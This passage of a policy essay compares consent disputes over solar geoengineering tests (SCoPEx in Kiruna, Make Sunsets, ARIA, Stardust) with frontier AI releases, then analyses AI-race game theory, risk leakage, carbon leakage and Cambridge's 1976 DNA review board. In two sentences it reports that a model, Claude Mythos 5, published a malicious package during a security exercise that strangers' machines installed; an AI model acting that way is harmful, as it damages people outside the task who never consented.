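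The Keutsch Group, the Harvard research team, first had to test the balloon's new steering and communication systems. It planned a flight for June 2021 from the Esrange Space Center near Kiruna, in far northern Sweden. The balloon would carry no particles or equipment for releasing them. The group called the flight rather standard and estimated that more than 300 stratospheric balloons had flown in 2019.

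The team chose Sweden largely for practical reasons. An American operator had cancelled, and the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation, which runs Esrange, had dates free that summer. Its balloons would also land in areas with very few people. But the area around Kiruna is part of the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, some of whom herd reindeer there.

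Harvard had set up an external advisory committee in 2019, and the team promised not to fly without its approval. The committee had no Swedish members, and nobody consulted the Saami. Oksanen (2023) recounts in *Dimming the midnight sun?* that the Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations in all four countries where the Saami live, learned of the flight in February 2021 from two campaign groups that opposed geoengineering.

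On 24 February the Saami Council sent the committee an open letter, *SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation in Kiruna* (2021), which three Swedish environmental groups also signed. On 31 March the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. The committee recommended that Harvard hear from the Swedish public before doing any SCoPEx research there, according to AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021). The committee expected a delay until 2022, but the balloon never flew.

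*An Update on SCoPEx*, by Shaw and Stock, reports that the team told the committee in August 2023 that it had suspended work, and that Harvard announced the end of the project in March 2024. The Saami Council had no legal power over the flight, but it persuaded people who did. Its role in ending the whole project is less certain. Keutsch told reporters that it was time to pursue other research, and Harvard kept its wider solar geoengineering programme.

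### Two objections in one letter

The letter's signatories objected to how Harvard had planned the flight. They complained that the team had made an agreement with the space company without, as they understood it, talking to the Swedish government, Swedish scientists or the Saami. They also pointed out that the committee consisted almost entirely of US citizens or residents appointed by Harvard.

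Keith disputed part of this, telling Kahn and Levien (2021), in *SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun*, that the team had consulted Swedish researchers and the government. He said the team had also offered to meet the Saami Council once the council raised concerns, but the council had declined.

The council declined because it also objected to the technology. Its vice president, Åsa Larsson Blind, acknowledged that the flight itself carried limited risks. She refused a meeting because it would look like a negotiation over changes that could make Harvard's tests acceptable. The letter warned that if the world relied on the particles and suddenly stopped releasing them, it would warm very quickly, which is known as termination shock. It also warned that the prospect of artificial cooling could weaken efforts to cut emissions. The signatories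 wanted no such research anywhere without "full, global consensus on its acceptability".

Harvard could have met the first objection by consulting the Saami a year earlier and putting Swedes on the committee, but the second would have required giving up the project. Moving the flight elsewhere would not have resolved the second objection. When Keith said the team was considering a flight in the United States, Larsson Blind replied that Indigenous peoples would speak out there too.

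The two objections also give the Saami different kinds of standing. Because their land lay under the flight path, they had a claim that a farmer in Bangladesh did not. But their claim as people who would live under an artificially cooled sky was the same as everyone else's, and they could neither consent to the technology nor refuse it on the farmer's behalf. She may want to know whether it works, because her country is already dangerously hot. An AI panel that refuses a model leaves people abroad roughly as they were, whereas giving up research on cooling leaves people in a climate that keeps getting warmer.

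### Free, prior and informed consent

Campaigners said SCoPEx had violated the Saami's right to free, prior and informed consent, according to Geoengineering Monitor's *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight*. Consent is free if nobody has pressured the people concerned, prior if they give it before the project starts, and informed if they know what the project involves. An Indigenous people gives or withholds this consent collectively, through its own institutions.

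The right appears in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples of 2007. Under the declaration, governments should consult Indigenous peoples in good faith to obtain their consent before approving a project that affects their lands. The declaration is not a treaty. An older labour convention on Indigenous rights is a treaty, but Sweden has not ratified it.

Lawyers disagree about how much power the right confers. In *Sámi Council resistance to a solar radiation management experiment*, Cooper describes two readings. Under the first, officials have a duty to consult, which they can reduce to a formality. Under the second, part of the decision passes to the people affected. The first reading would have entitled the Saami to a meeting, while the second might have entitled them to stop the flight.

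The right can work well for a local project. Australian researchers who sprayed seawater to brighten clouds over the Great Barrier Reef got the consent of the area's traditional owners, the Manduburra, and an observer from the Manduburra's organisation took part. But even locally, it can be hard to know who speaks for a people. Oksanen also describes an ocean fertilisation experiment off British Columbia. One of the two Haida band councils on the islands approved it, but many Haida rejected it and felt the council had not spoken for the majority.

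The right is much harder to apply to the whole planet because it depends on a people's connection to particular land. Large-scale cooling would affect the land of every Indigenous people, and there are thousands. If each had a veto, a single refusal would decide the matter for eight billion people. Without vetoes, the right would protect a people against a dam but not against a change in its rainfall. The farmer in Bangladesh, whose crops depend on the rain just as much, would have no such right unless she belonged to an Indigenous people.

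An AI release has the same global reach, but the patients in Nairobi have no local connection to it, such as living under a flight path. This right therefore offers them even less than it offered the Saami.

### Balloons in Mexico

In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released weather balloons filled with sulphur dioxide in the Mexican state of Baja California, according to Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*. The company funds its releases by selling "cooling credits" and was not doing research. The Degrees Initiative's *Solar geoengineering stunt in Mexico prompts calls for governance discussions* says the company had neither sought permission nor consulted local people.

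In January 2023 Mexico's government announced that it would ban solar geoengineering experiments in the country. The company Make Sunsets said it would stop operating there and began launching from Nevada and California, where Mexico had no say.

The releases were far too small to affect the climate. In 2025 the company told the US Environmental Protection Agency that its balloons had released about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide in total (Poulin, 2026, *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*). The eruption of Mount Pinatubo released millions of tons. So Mexico, like the Saami Council, was reacting to the lack of permission and to where the technology might lead more than to any damage.

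The announced ban would also cover research. Daly argues in *“Make Sunsets” in Mexico* that governments should distinguish experiments that aim to answer a scientific question from releases that aim to cool the planet, and judge each case separately. Otherwise, one irresponsible company can get careful scientists banned too. A government that responded to a reckless AI release by banning all work on dangerous models could make the same mistake, because it would also stop the evaluators who look for the dangers.

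### Britain's outdoor experiments

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, is spending £56.8 million on research into cooling the climate. The programme includes five outdoor experiments. One pumps seawater onto Arctic ice to thicken it, two spray seawater to brighten clouds, and one tests whether electric charge affects clouds. In the fifth, a balloon will carry a container holding milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere and bring all the dust back.

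*Exploring Climate Cooling* (Symes, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the ice experiment was under way in Nunavut, northern Canada, and ARIA was supporting further cloud work at the Great Barrier Reef. The other three teams were still looking for sites, and ARIA had not confirmed any UK location.

ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance* requires any effects of an experiment to disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. Each team must consult people near the site, who can help design the experiment, and ARIA puts it on hold if local support is insufficient. An independent committee then reviews the plan. Its members include the head of an Indian research institute, a scholar of Indigenous rights, and Shuchi Talati, who also served on Harvard's committee. ARIA's chief executive, who answers to the British Parliament, makes the final decision and must explain any decision to overrule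 the committee. Committee members can criticise the final decision publicly.

This is a clear improvement on Kiruna, because the teams must approach local people before ARIA approves a test. Skipping that step can get a project stopped. In 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, learned from a newspaper that university researchers were spraying salt water from a retired aircraft carrier there, and voted unanimously to halt the work.

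ARIA treats consent as a local matter. In February 2026 a member of the public wrote to it, "I, do not consent to geoengineering activities conducted above my head". ARIA replied, in *Complaint and Environmental Information Regulations 2004 Request* (2026), that no outdoor experiments had yet taken place in the UK and that it would consult the communities near any site it chose. The writer was mistaken, since nobody was spraying anything overhead. But someone who objected to the technology itself would have got much the same answer, and a person in Kenya would have even less chance of influencing the decision.

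### Stardust

Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company founded in 2023, is developing sunlight-reflecting particles and systems to spread and monitor them. It has raised $75 million and wants governments as customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). It has hired lobbyists in Washington to seek a regulatory framework and possible government contracts.

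In 2025 Politico reported that Stardust had told potential investors two years earlier about outdoor experiments with "test particles" at low altitude, which the public had not known about. According to SRM360's *Stardust*, the company said these were checks of its measuring equipment, using materials such as the white smoke from air shows, and did not count as geoengineering experiments. The smoke may well have been harmless, but the company decided on its own what counted as an experiment, so nobody else could disagree until afterwards.

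Stardust has since become more open. It published papers on its particles in 2026 and says it has no current plans for outdoor tests. It has also written a voluntary code of conduct, according to E&E News' *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*. Frontier AI companies have likewise written the safety rules they use to judge their own models.

The company's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, says that governments would make any decision about deployment. But a single customer government could still decide for the whole world. Even if its citizens endorsed the purchase through a panel, the farmer in Bangladesh would have no more say than the patients in Nairobi.

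| Project | Who was asked | Who was not asked | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoPEx test flight | Harvard's committee and, according to Keith, Swedish scientists and officials | The Saami, until they objected, and people in other countries | Harvard and the Swedish Space Corporation, both of which relied on the committee |
| Make Sunsets in Mexico | The company's investors and customers | Mexican authorities and local people | Mexico's government, on its own territory |
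| ARIA's outdoor experiments | People near each site and an independent committee | People elsewhere | ARIA's chief executive and any authority whose permit the team needs |
| Stardust | Investors and, through lobbyists, US officials | The public in every country | The company and any government whose contract or airspace it needs |

### Does research need the world's consent?

In 2009, before the Saami Council demanded a global consensus, the American scholars David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer argued for something similar in *Toward Ethical Norms and Institutions for Climate Engineering Research*. They started from medical ethics, in which researchers may not experiment on people without their consent. A test large enough to change the climate would make everyone a research subject, so they proposed that scientists obtain the consent of the global public, expressed through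 governments, before starting empirical research. They also wanted researchers to distribute risks and benefits fairly and to make each experiment no larger than its question required.

Pak-Hang Wong complained in *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016) that writers on the subject often demand consent without explaining which kind they mean. A government's agreement is at best consent by an authorised representative, and many governments have no such authority from their people.

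The medical comparison also fits a large test much better than a small one. A drug trial needs the consent of those who take the drug, but not of everyone whose doctor might prescribe it one day. By that standard, a flight without particles had no research subjects abroad. Edward Parson and David Keith proposed a rule along these lines in *Science* in 2013. They would let very small experiments go ahead with openness and ordinary regulation, and place a moratorium on very large ones. Keith hoped to run small experiments himself, so he stood to benefit from this rule, but it does match the permission required to the physical risk.

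Opponents of research can reply that, unlike a patient offered a drug after its trial, nobody could opt out of a cooler planet. If people abroad expect no say over deployment, the research stage may be their only chance to refuse. Oksanen reports that Indigenous peoples have learned this from projects on their own land, where money already spent becomes a reason to continue. Hundreds of researchers have signed a call for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, under which governments would stop funding the research.

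The strength of this reply depends on how much a test changes the chance of deployment. Suppose a whole research programme raises that chance from 10% to 11%. A person's stake in the programme is then a hundredth of her stake in deployment, and her stake in one equipment flight is much smaller. The programme could also lower the chance by showing that the particles damage the ozone layer. The possible effect on deployment is a reason to give people abroad a hearing on the whole programme, but only a weak reason to let any one of them veto a single flight.

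In a 2013 book chapter, Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer changed their position. They accepted that universal consent was impractical and asked instead for a politically legitimate body to decide on global trials. Landemore also gives up on everyone's consent and looks for legitimacy elsewhere. But the world has no such body to decide on solar geoengineering, and governments have struggled even to begin discussing one.

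### Governments that could not agree on a study

At the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi in February 2024, governments discussed a Swiss proposal for an expert group to examine the risks and benefits of solar geoengineering. African governments, supported by Mexico and others, wanted the text to lean towards a ban on using the technology. The United States, Saudi Arabia and others would not accept this. The assembly tries to decide by consensus, and Switzerland withdrew the proposal.

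This deadlock stopped no outdoor tests, because no treaty specifically regulates the technology and each country can allow tests on its own territory. If research required the consent of governments, the deadlock would have stopped every test. The effect of a deadlock therefore depends on the default rule, and countries that want to go ahead have little reason to compromise when that rule lets them. The same is true of frontier AI, since developers may release a model unless someone with authority forbids it.

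Simulations have gone no better than the real talks. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three two-day exercises in which 35 academics, policy experts and campaigners played governments and other parties in a crisis over stratospheric particles. None produced an agreed framework. Players used the unclear line between research and deployment to protect their own countries' experiments, and players representing countries without the means to check the evidence could not take part on equal terms. These were role-plays with few participants, so they cannot predict what governments would do, but they show how negotiators can use a vague definition as a bargaining tool. A country that wanted to keep its AI industry out of an agreement could similarly call a wide release a "test".

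The field is growing. Heatmap News reported in *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) that more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik in October 2026 for a closed-door summit on intervening in the climate, and that participants were still deeply divided over money and governance.

### How far the parallel with AI goes

In both fields, the people near a test and the people at risk from the finished technology are different groups, and developers can consult the first much more easily. A panel in the host country would resemble the communities that ARIA consults. Its agreement could make a test acceptable locally, but it could not resolve objections to the technology from people abroad.

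The Kiruna case also suggests that people abroad are most likely to be heard when they can reach someone with the power to stop a project. The Saami Council had Swedish allies and could write to the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation, and Harvard had promised to wait for a committee's approval. To give Kenyans similar influence, the host country could require its panel to answer their objections before voting. But the panel would have to be free to say no, as the Swedish Space Corporation was.

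The comparison is weakest on commercial pressure. SCoPEx depended largely on philanthropy and had no product to sell, so Harvard could cancel it without losing customers. A frontier developer that cancels a release may lose billions in revenue and fall behind its rivals, and its government may lose taxes and a strategic advantage. The Saami Council's success is therefore poor evidence that objections from abroad would stop an AI company. Stardust is a better comparison, although its $75 million is little by AI industry standards and its only likely customers are governments. Keith, who has spent years promoting geoengineering research, told DW he was much more sceptical of private money where "the whole issue is trust".

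The gap between a test and full use is also much wider for solar geoengineering than for AI. By some estimates, building the infrastructure for stratospheric cooling would take two decades. Aircraft would then have to keep replacing the particles, which fall out of the air within months or a few years. People who failed to stop a test would therefore have other chances to object. An AI developer tests nearly the same system that it later releases, sometimes only weeks before the release. The test itself may also harm strangers, as happened when Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package during a security exercise.

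A large stratospheric balloon is also hard to hide. The SCoPEx platform weighed about 600 kilograms and needed a launch site, and the team had described its plans on a public website, which gave opponents months to organise. Stardust's smoke and the first Make Sunsets balloons showed that smaller tests are easier to miss. Nobody outside an AI company can see a test on its servers. The people whose machines installed the package from Claude Mythos 5 could not have objected beforehand because they did not know about the test.

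## Models of what happens when one country restrains its developers alone

The Swedish Space Corporation could stop Harvard's flight because the balloon needed a launch site. A frontier AI model needs servers and engineers, which a developer can find in many countries, and rivals abroad may already have similar models. A panel that refuses a model may therefore move the danger abroad instead of removing it. Risk leakage is the share of the risk reduced at home that reappears abroad because the activity moves or rivals speed up. It largely determines whether unilateral restraint (one country limiting its own developers while others do not) protects the patients in Nairobi.

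### How much of the reduction survives

Suppose restraint removes a risk d at home, measured in expected deaths. A share m of the restrained work moves abroad, where the same work is k times as risky, perhaps because the rules are laxer. The work that moves creates a risk of k × m × d, so the world's total risk falls by

(1 − km)d.

If m is 0.3, total risk falls by 40% of d when k is 2 but rises by 20% of d when k is 4. For the AI model in the earlier examples, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, d is 8,300. Refusing that model would therefore lower total risk by about 3,300 at k = 2 and raise it by about 1,700 at k = 4.

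Risk can leak in several ways. A developer may open an office in a country with no panel, or its engineers may join a foreign rival. Customers who wanted the refused model may buy from that rival, which can spend the extra revenue on computing power. A trailing rival may speed up because it now has a chance of winning. People may not need a developer at all if they can copy or download a comparable model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American labs and policymakers fear losing the lead to China, whose downloadable models are catching up. The formula covers all these channels if m is the foreign work that restraint causes, as a share of the work it stops.

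Restraint can also spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice once a few recruits have done so. Amodei has a stake in believing this, and a country that refuses a model has no recruits to spread its practices, but a foreign government might copy its panel.

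Rivals may also slow down because the leader does. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field, so if the leader slows down, the others may have less to catch up with. If such effects reduce risk abroad by b × d, the net reduction is (1 − km + b)d. At m = 0.3 and k = 4, restraint would lower total risk if b were above 0.2.

### A stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma

How a rival responds depends on what it wants. Suppose the host country and one rival each choose to pace (develop slowly enough for safety work to keep up) or to race. The table gives the host country's payoffs in two possible games, and the rival's payoffs are symmetric.

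| What the two countries do | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| Host paces, rival races | 0 | 0 |
| Host races, rival paces | 3 | 5 |

The stag hunt is named after a parable of Rousseau's in which hunters can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. Each country does best by pacing if the other paces. If the host thinks the rival will pace with probability q, pacing yields 4q on average and racing yields 3q + 2(1 − q), so pacing is better when q is above two-thirds.

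In the prisoner's dilemma, if the rival restrains its developers, a country gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraining its own. If the rival races, the country gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining its developers. Racing is best whatever the rival does, so both countries race and get 2 each when they could have had 4 each. Trust alone would not help, because a country that was sure its rival would restrain its developers would still race.

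Kenya is not a player in either game, but the players may care about harm to it. Suppose racing by either country or both does harm abroad worth 2 on the same scale, and the host country gives that harm a weight of w. Its payoff from racing alone is then 5 − 2w, which is less than 4 once w is above 0.5. At a weight of 1, the host country is back in the stag hunt, with the same two-thirds threshold. A panel that cared enough about foreigners could therefore lead the host country to prefer restraint if its rival also restrained, though the rival might still prefer to race.

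### Who thinks the AI race is which

Axios calls the AI race a classic prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by assuming that each country wants to maximise its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula leaves out catastrophe, so under it, slowing down for safety can only hurt a country. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who says "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button," and disagrees with him.

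Landemore and Tang think the race is a stag hunt, between companies and between countries. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma". They argue that the race would make loss of control and war between great powers more likely, so states that put survival first should prefer to cooperate.

According to the forum post, building alone beats a joint pause only when the probability of doom is below W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from doom. Above that threshold, the race becomes a stag hunt. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. At a risk of one in a thousand, the race is a stag hunt only if doom is more than 999 times as bad.

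Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) also derive both games from one model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most economic and military work in place of people. The first to succeed gets A, the other gets B, and both lose c if either accelerated. A country that stays on baseline while its rival accelerates finishes first with probability x, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is less than (0.5 − x)(A − B). If c is greater, joint caution is stable. With A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 12, and joint caution is stable when c is above 12.

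Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries lose the full c as soon as one accelerates, which means that neither can reduce the danger alone. Their model is therefore of little help in judging whether restraint works when the other country accelerates.

Public statements by AI leaders are weak evidence about which game they are in. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied "I think so", and Amodei agreed, according to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). But players in both games prefer pacing together to racing together. The games differ in whether a country would still pace if it knew its rival was pacing and could itself race without being caught.

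Better evidence would come from a country that opened its laboratories to a rival's inspectors without first demanding the same. In a stag hunt, this may persuade the rival to pace its own development, but in a prisoner's dilemma the rival would race anyway. Companies have taken a small step of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, whatever other companies did. Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge. However, Landemore and Tang point out that evaluators engaged by the labs cannot reassure a rival government. Amodei also did not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone, and left limits on speed to later agreements between companies and governments.

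### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

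Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity, so at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues work out the equilibrium, in which no team can do better if only it changes its safety level.

The table applies their formulas to a race where μ is 2, so the largest possible capability gap between teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

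| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Disaster becomes more likely with more enmity between teams and, in most cases, with more teams. Surprisingly, information about capabilities also makes it more likely. Two teams that know nothing about their capabilities cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result, and here both take full precautions. A leading team that can see a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

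The model by Armstrong and colleagues can be applied to a case they do not consider, in which a government forces one team to be fully safe. With two teams, full information, an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, an ordinary race carries an 80% risk of disaster because the leader has to drop most of its precautions to stay in front. If the leader must be fully safe, the rival can overtake it by giving up slightly more than a fifth of its own precautions, and the risk falls to about 20%.

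If the leader is ahead by 0.8, restraint has the opposite effect. Without restraint, the race would carry a 20% risk of disaster. To beat a restrained leader, a rival has to give up four-fifths of its precautions, which raises the risk to about 80%. The rival accepts this because it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, it would rather lose.

### What the models of 2025 and 2026 add

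Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat a catastrophe as much worse than losing the race. Some of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. In their model, a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A country that pauses takes full precautions and is slower, but it can still win.

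Suppose two equally capable countries compete in their scenario where the winner takes everything and a small lead matters a lot. Their formulas imply that each country will race, whatever the other does, if it thinks a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it thinks a catastrophe is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, it will pause if the other does. Above 8.9 times, it will pause even if the other races.

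The same formulas give the effect of a lone pause. If both countries race, the risk of catastrophe is 15%, half of it from each. If one pauses, the other's chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%, and the total risk falls to 12.3%. The pause removes 7.5 percentage points of risk at home, but leakage abroad offsets about 64% of that (m = 0.64, k = 1). A lone pause by a leader with an 88% chance of winning when both race reduces the risk more, from 15% to 5.7%.

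A strong leader's restraint lowers the risk in Roussel and colleagues' model but can raise it in Armstrong and colleagues', because Roussel and colleagues fix the danger of racing at 15%, whereas Armstrong and colleagues let a desperate rival drop as many precautions as it needs to. A panel therefore needs to know how much extra risk a trailing developer would take to catch up, and whether that risk would actually speed it up.

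In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can continuously adjust their speed. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Danger arises when the leader's capabilities exceed what safety research can handle, and it grows as they exceed it further. When the danger is low, racing is stable but lasting joint pacing is not. When it is moderate, either can be stable. When it is high, only joint pacing is stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

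In a pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up and only then slows. If a foreign developer sped up after a panel's refusal, this would not by itself prove that restraint had failed. But the host country would have to give up its lead before learning whether the foreign developer would slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh also qualify the 2013 result about information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once, so information only tells them how close the race is. Firms that keep adjusting can also use it to see whether a rival has slowed, and respond. At moderate risk, the longer a firm can hide its internal progress, the harder pacing is to sustain. If a panel blocks a release but the developer keeps improving the model in private, the block may therefore do little to reassure a rival. But in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that faster news does not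 always help, because firms with moderate trust in each other's rationality may each wait to see the other stop first.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. In a large enough market, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. This suggests that a country could slow the race by withdrawing its developers. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone has full information and enmity is 1, going from five teams to four lowers the risk from 67% to 61%. That assumes the fifth team's engineers do not join the other four.

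### "Others will do it anyway"

A witness may tell the panel to approve a model because a rival will release a similar one anyway. Developers already make similar arguments. Quartz (2026) reports Anthropic's view that a pause by a single lab would change who leads the field without producing the wider deliberation needed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei says that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

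The moral reply is that a wrong does not become permissible because someone else would also commit it. A man who stores explosives against his neighbour's wall is not excused because another tenant would have done the same. If the patients in Nairobi have a right not to be endangered, the host country violates it by approving the release, and the rival is responsible for its own violation. This reply removes an excuse but does not show that the release was wrong. It also will not persuade someone who counts only outcomes, and it is weaker against the claim that approving a fairly safe model would keep a more dangerous one off the market, since approval might then protect the patients.

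The host country's release can still cause harm when a rival also releases a model. If the rival will release an equally dangerous model regardless, and the two models would fail independently, approving the host's model roughly doubles the expected toll, from 8,300 to 16,600. The rival's plans are a reason to approve only if the host's model would displace the rival's, or if a second model would add almost no danger, as might happen if the first had already given attackers everything they needed.

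Refusing the first model can give people time to prepare, even when the second model adds no danger. Suppose the rival's model comes out four months later and hospitals use the delay to install backup systems that cut the expected toll by a tenth, saving 830 lives. If the medicines would have saved 10,000 lives a year, the delay also causes about 3,300 deaths, so a panel that counts only expected deaths should approve the first model. If the chance of failure were one in a hundred, the delay would save 8,300 lives and the panel should refuse.

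The prediction can also be self-fulfilling. In a stag hunt, a rival that expects the host country to approve every model has a good reason to race. But panels are not very good at reassuring rivals, because choosing a new panel by lottery for each decision makes the host country hard to predict. If each panel has an 80% chance of refusing a dangerous model, the chance that three in a row refuse is only 51%, below the two-thirds that the rival needs in the game above. It would be more reassuring if a single panel approved a standing promise to hold back for as long as the rival does.

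The panel could also vote twice, first on whether the model would be acceptable if no rival were going to release one, and then on what to do given the rivals' plans. Members who thought the model too dangerous but saw no point in refusing it would have to say so openly. The panel should also hear about rivals' plans from someone other than the developer, because the developer profits if members believe refusal is useless.

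### Numbers nobody has measured

Nobody has measured m or k for frontier AI. Researchers have measured leakage in some other activities, but AI work may move more easily. Nobody knows how far restraint spreads (b), how likely a rival government is to pace if it expects the host country to do so (q), how much speed a developer gains by dropping precautions, or how large the benefit of finishing first is.

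The models replace these unknowns with simplifying assumptions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explicitly assumes two identical players and a fixed rate of progress in safety research. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative shared risks could create conditions for cooperation, but this does not show whether governments see those risks as large enough to justify cooperating.

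A panel can still work out how high the unknown numbers would have to be for its refusal to increase total risk. Ignoring any restraint that spreads to other countries, total risk rises only if km is above 1. If evaluators thought foreign work was at most twice as risky, the refusal would have to cause more than half as much work abroad as it stopped at home. If they thought foreign work could be ten times as risky, a tenth as much would be enough to cancel the benefit.

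## The record of activity moving abroad after one country restricts it

Economists have studied leakage most closely in climate policy, because a carbon price in one country may move steelmaking to another. They measure carbon leakage as the rise in emissions abroad that a policy causes, divided by the cut in emissions at home. At a rate of 27%, cutting 100 tonnes at home reduces global emissions by 73 tonnes. This rate corresponds to the product of k and m in the leakage formula, because it reflects how polluting the foreign factories are.

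### Carbon prices

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 64 studies of schemes that cap emissions and let companies trade permits. Twenty-five of the studies used models to predict a leakage rate, with estimates from −8.25% to 90% and a mean of 27%. A negative rate means that emissions abroad fell too, for example because cleaner technology spread. If refusing the risky AI model had the mean leakage rate, it would lower the expected toll by about 6,000 deaths, compared with 8,300 if there were no leakage. At 90%, the reduction would be 830 deaths.

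The models predict that the leakage rate falls by almost five percentage points for each additional 10% of global emissions that a scheme covers. In one model the review cites, leakage through lost competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's effort.

Researchers who looked for leakage after real carbon prices took effect found less of it. Chen and colleagues found no significant effect in three pooled studies of international trade, or in four studies of companies shifting emissions between their own sites. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) used company reports from 2007 to 2014 to track where multinationals emitted. According to the review, it found no significant evidence that these companies had moved emissions out of the EU.

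However, these results may reflect gentle policies more than companies' reluctance to move. During most of the years studied, the EU gave vulnerable industries many free permits. If a panel refuses a developer's model, the developer gets nothing comparable. In China's regional trial schemes, some companies shifted emissions to sister firms outside the schemes even though the carbon price averaged only $5 a tonne.

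Four studies found that new investment did move. Companies regulated by the European or Chinese schemes set up more subsidiaries or invested more elsewhere, although one study judged the overall effect small. A company rarely abandons a working steel mill, but it can build the next one in another country. If AI companies did the same with data centres, any leakage caused by a panel's refusal might not be visible for several years.

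### A lay board in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1976 the city of Cambridge, home to Harvard and MIT, asked a group of residents to judge recombinant DNA research, which some scientists thought could start an epidemic. This research splices genes from one organism into another, often a bacterium. That June, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that ranked experiments by the containment they needed, from P1 (the least strict) to P4. Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory.

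A local newspaper reported the plan, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings. In July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the moratorium covered only experiments that required P3 or P4 containment. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the council later extended it by three months.

The city also appointed a review board, without using a lottery. Its members included a physician, a former mayor, neighbourhood leaders and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company. Cambridge Day, a local news outlet, says that none of them had done biology research and that they heard both sides like a jury.

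While the board was working, the MIT biologist and Nobel laureate David Baltimore predicted that many top researchers would leave unless the city lifted the ban. The chairman of Harvard's biology department said he knew of nobody who would (McGinn 1976, *Nobel Laureate Predicts Exodus Due to DNA Ban*). A Harvard historian of science suspected that Baltimore was trying to gain leverage over the board.

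By then the ban had directly affected one Harvard researcher, Tom Maniatis. Harvard MCB's *Tom Maniatis* describes how he moved to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, where his team made the first full-length DNA copy of a mammalian gene's transcript. He then joined the California Institute of Technology after reading that Cambridge had extended its moratorium. Safety rules at Caltech still required his team to change clothes in an anteroom and sterilise everything that went in or out of the laboratory. Maniatis returned to Harvard in 1981.

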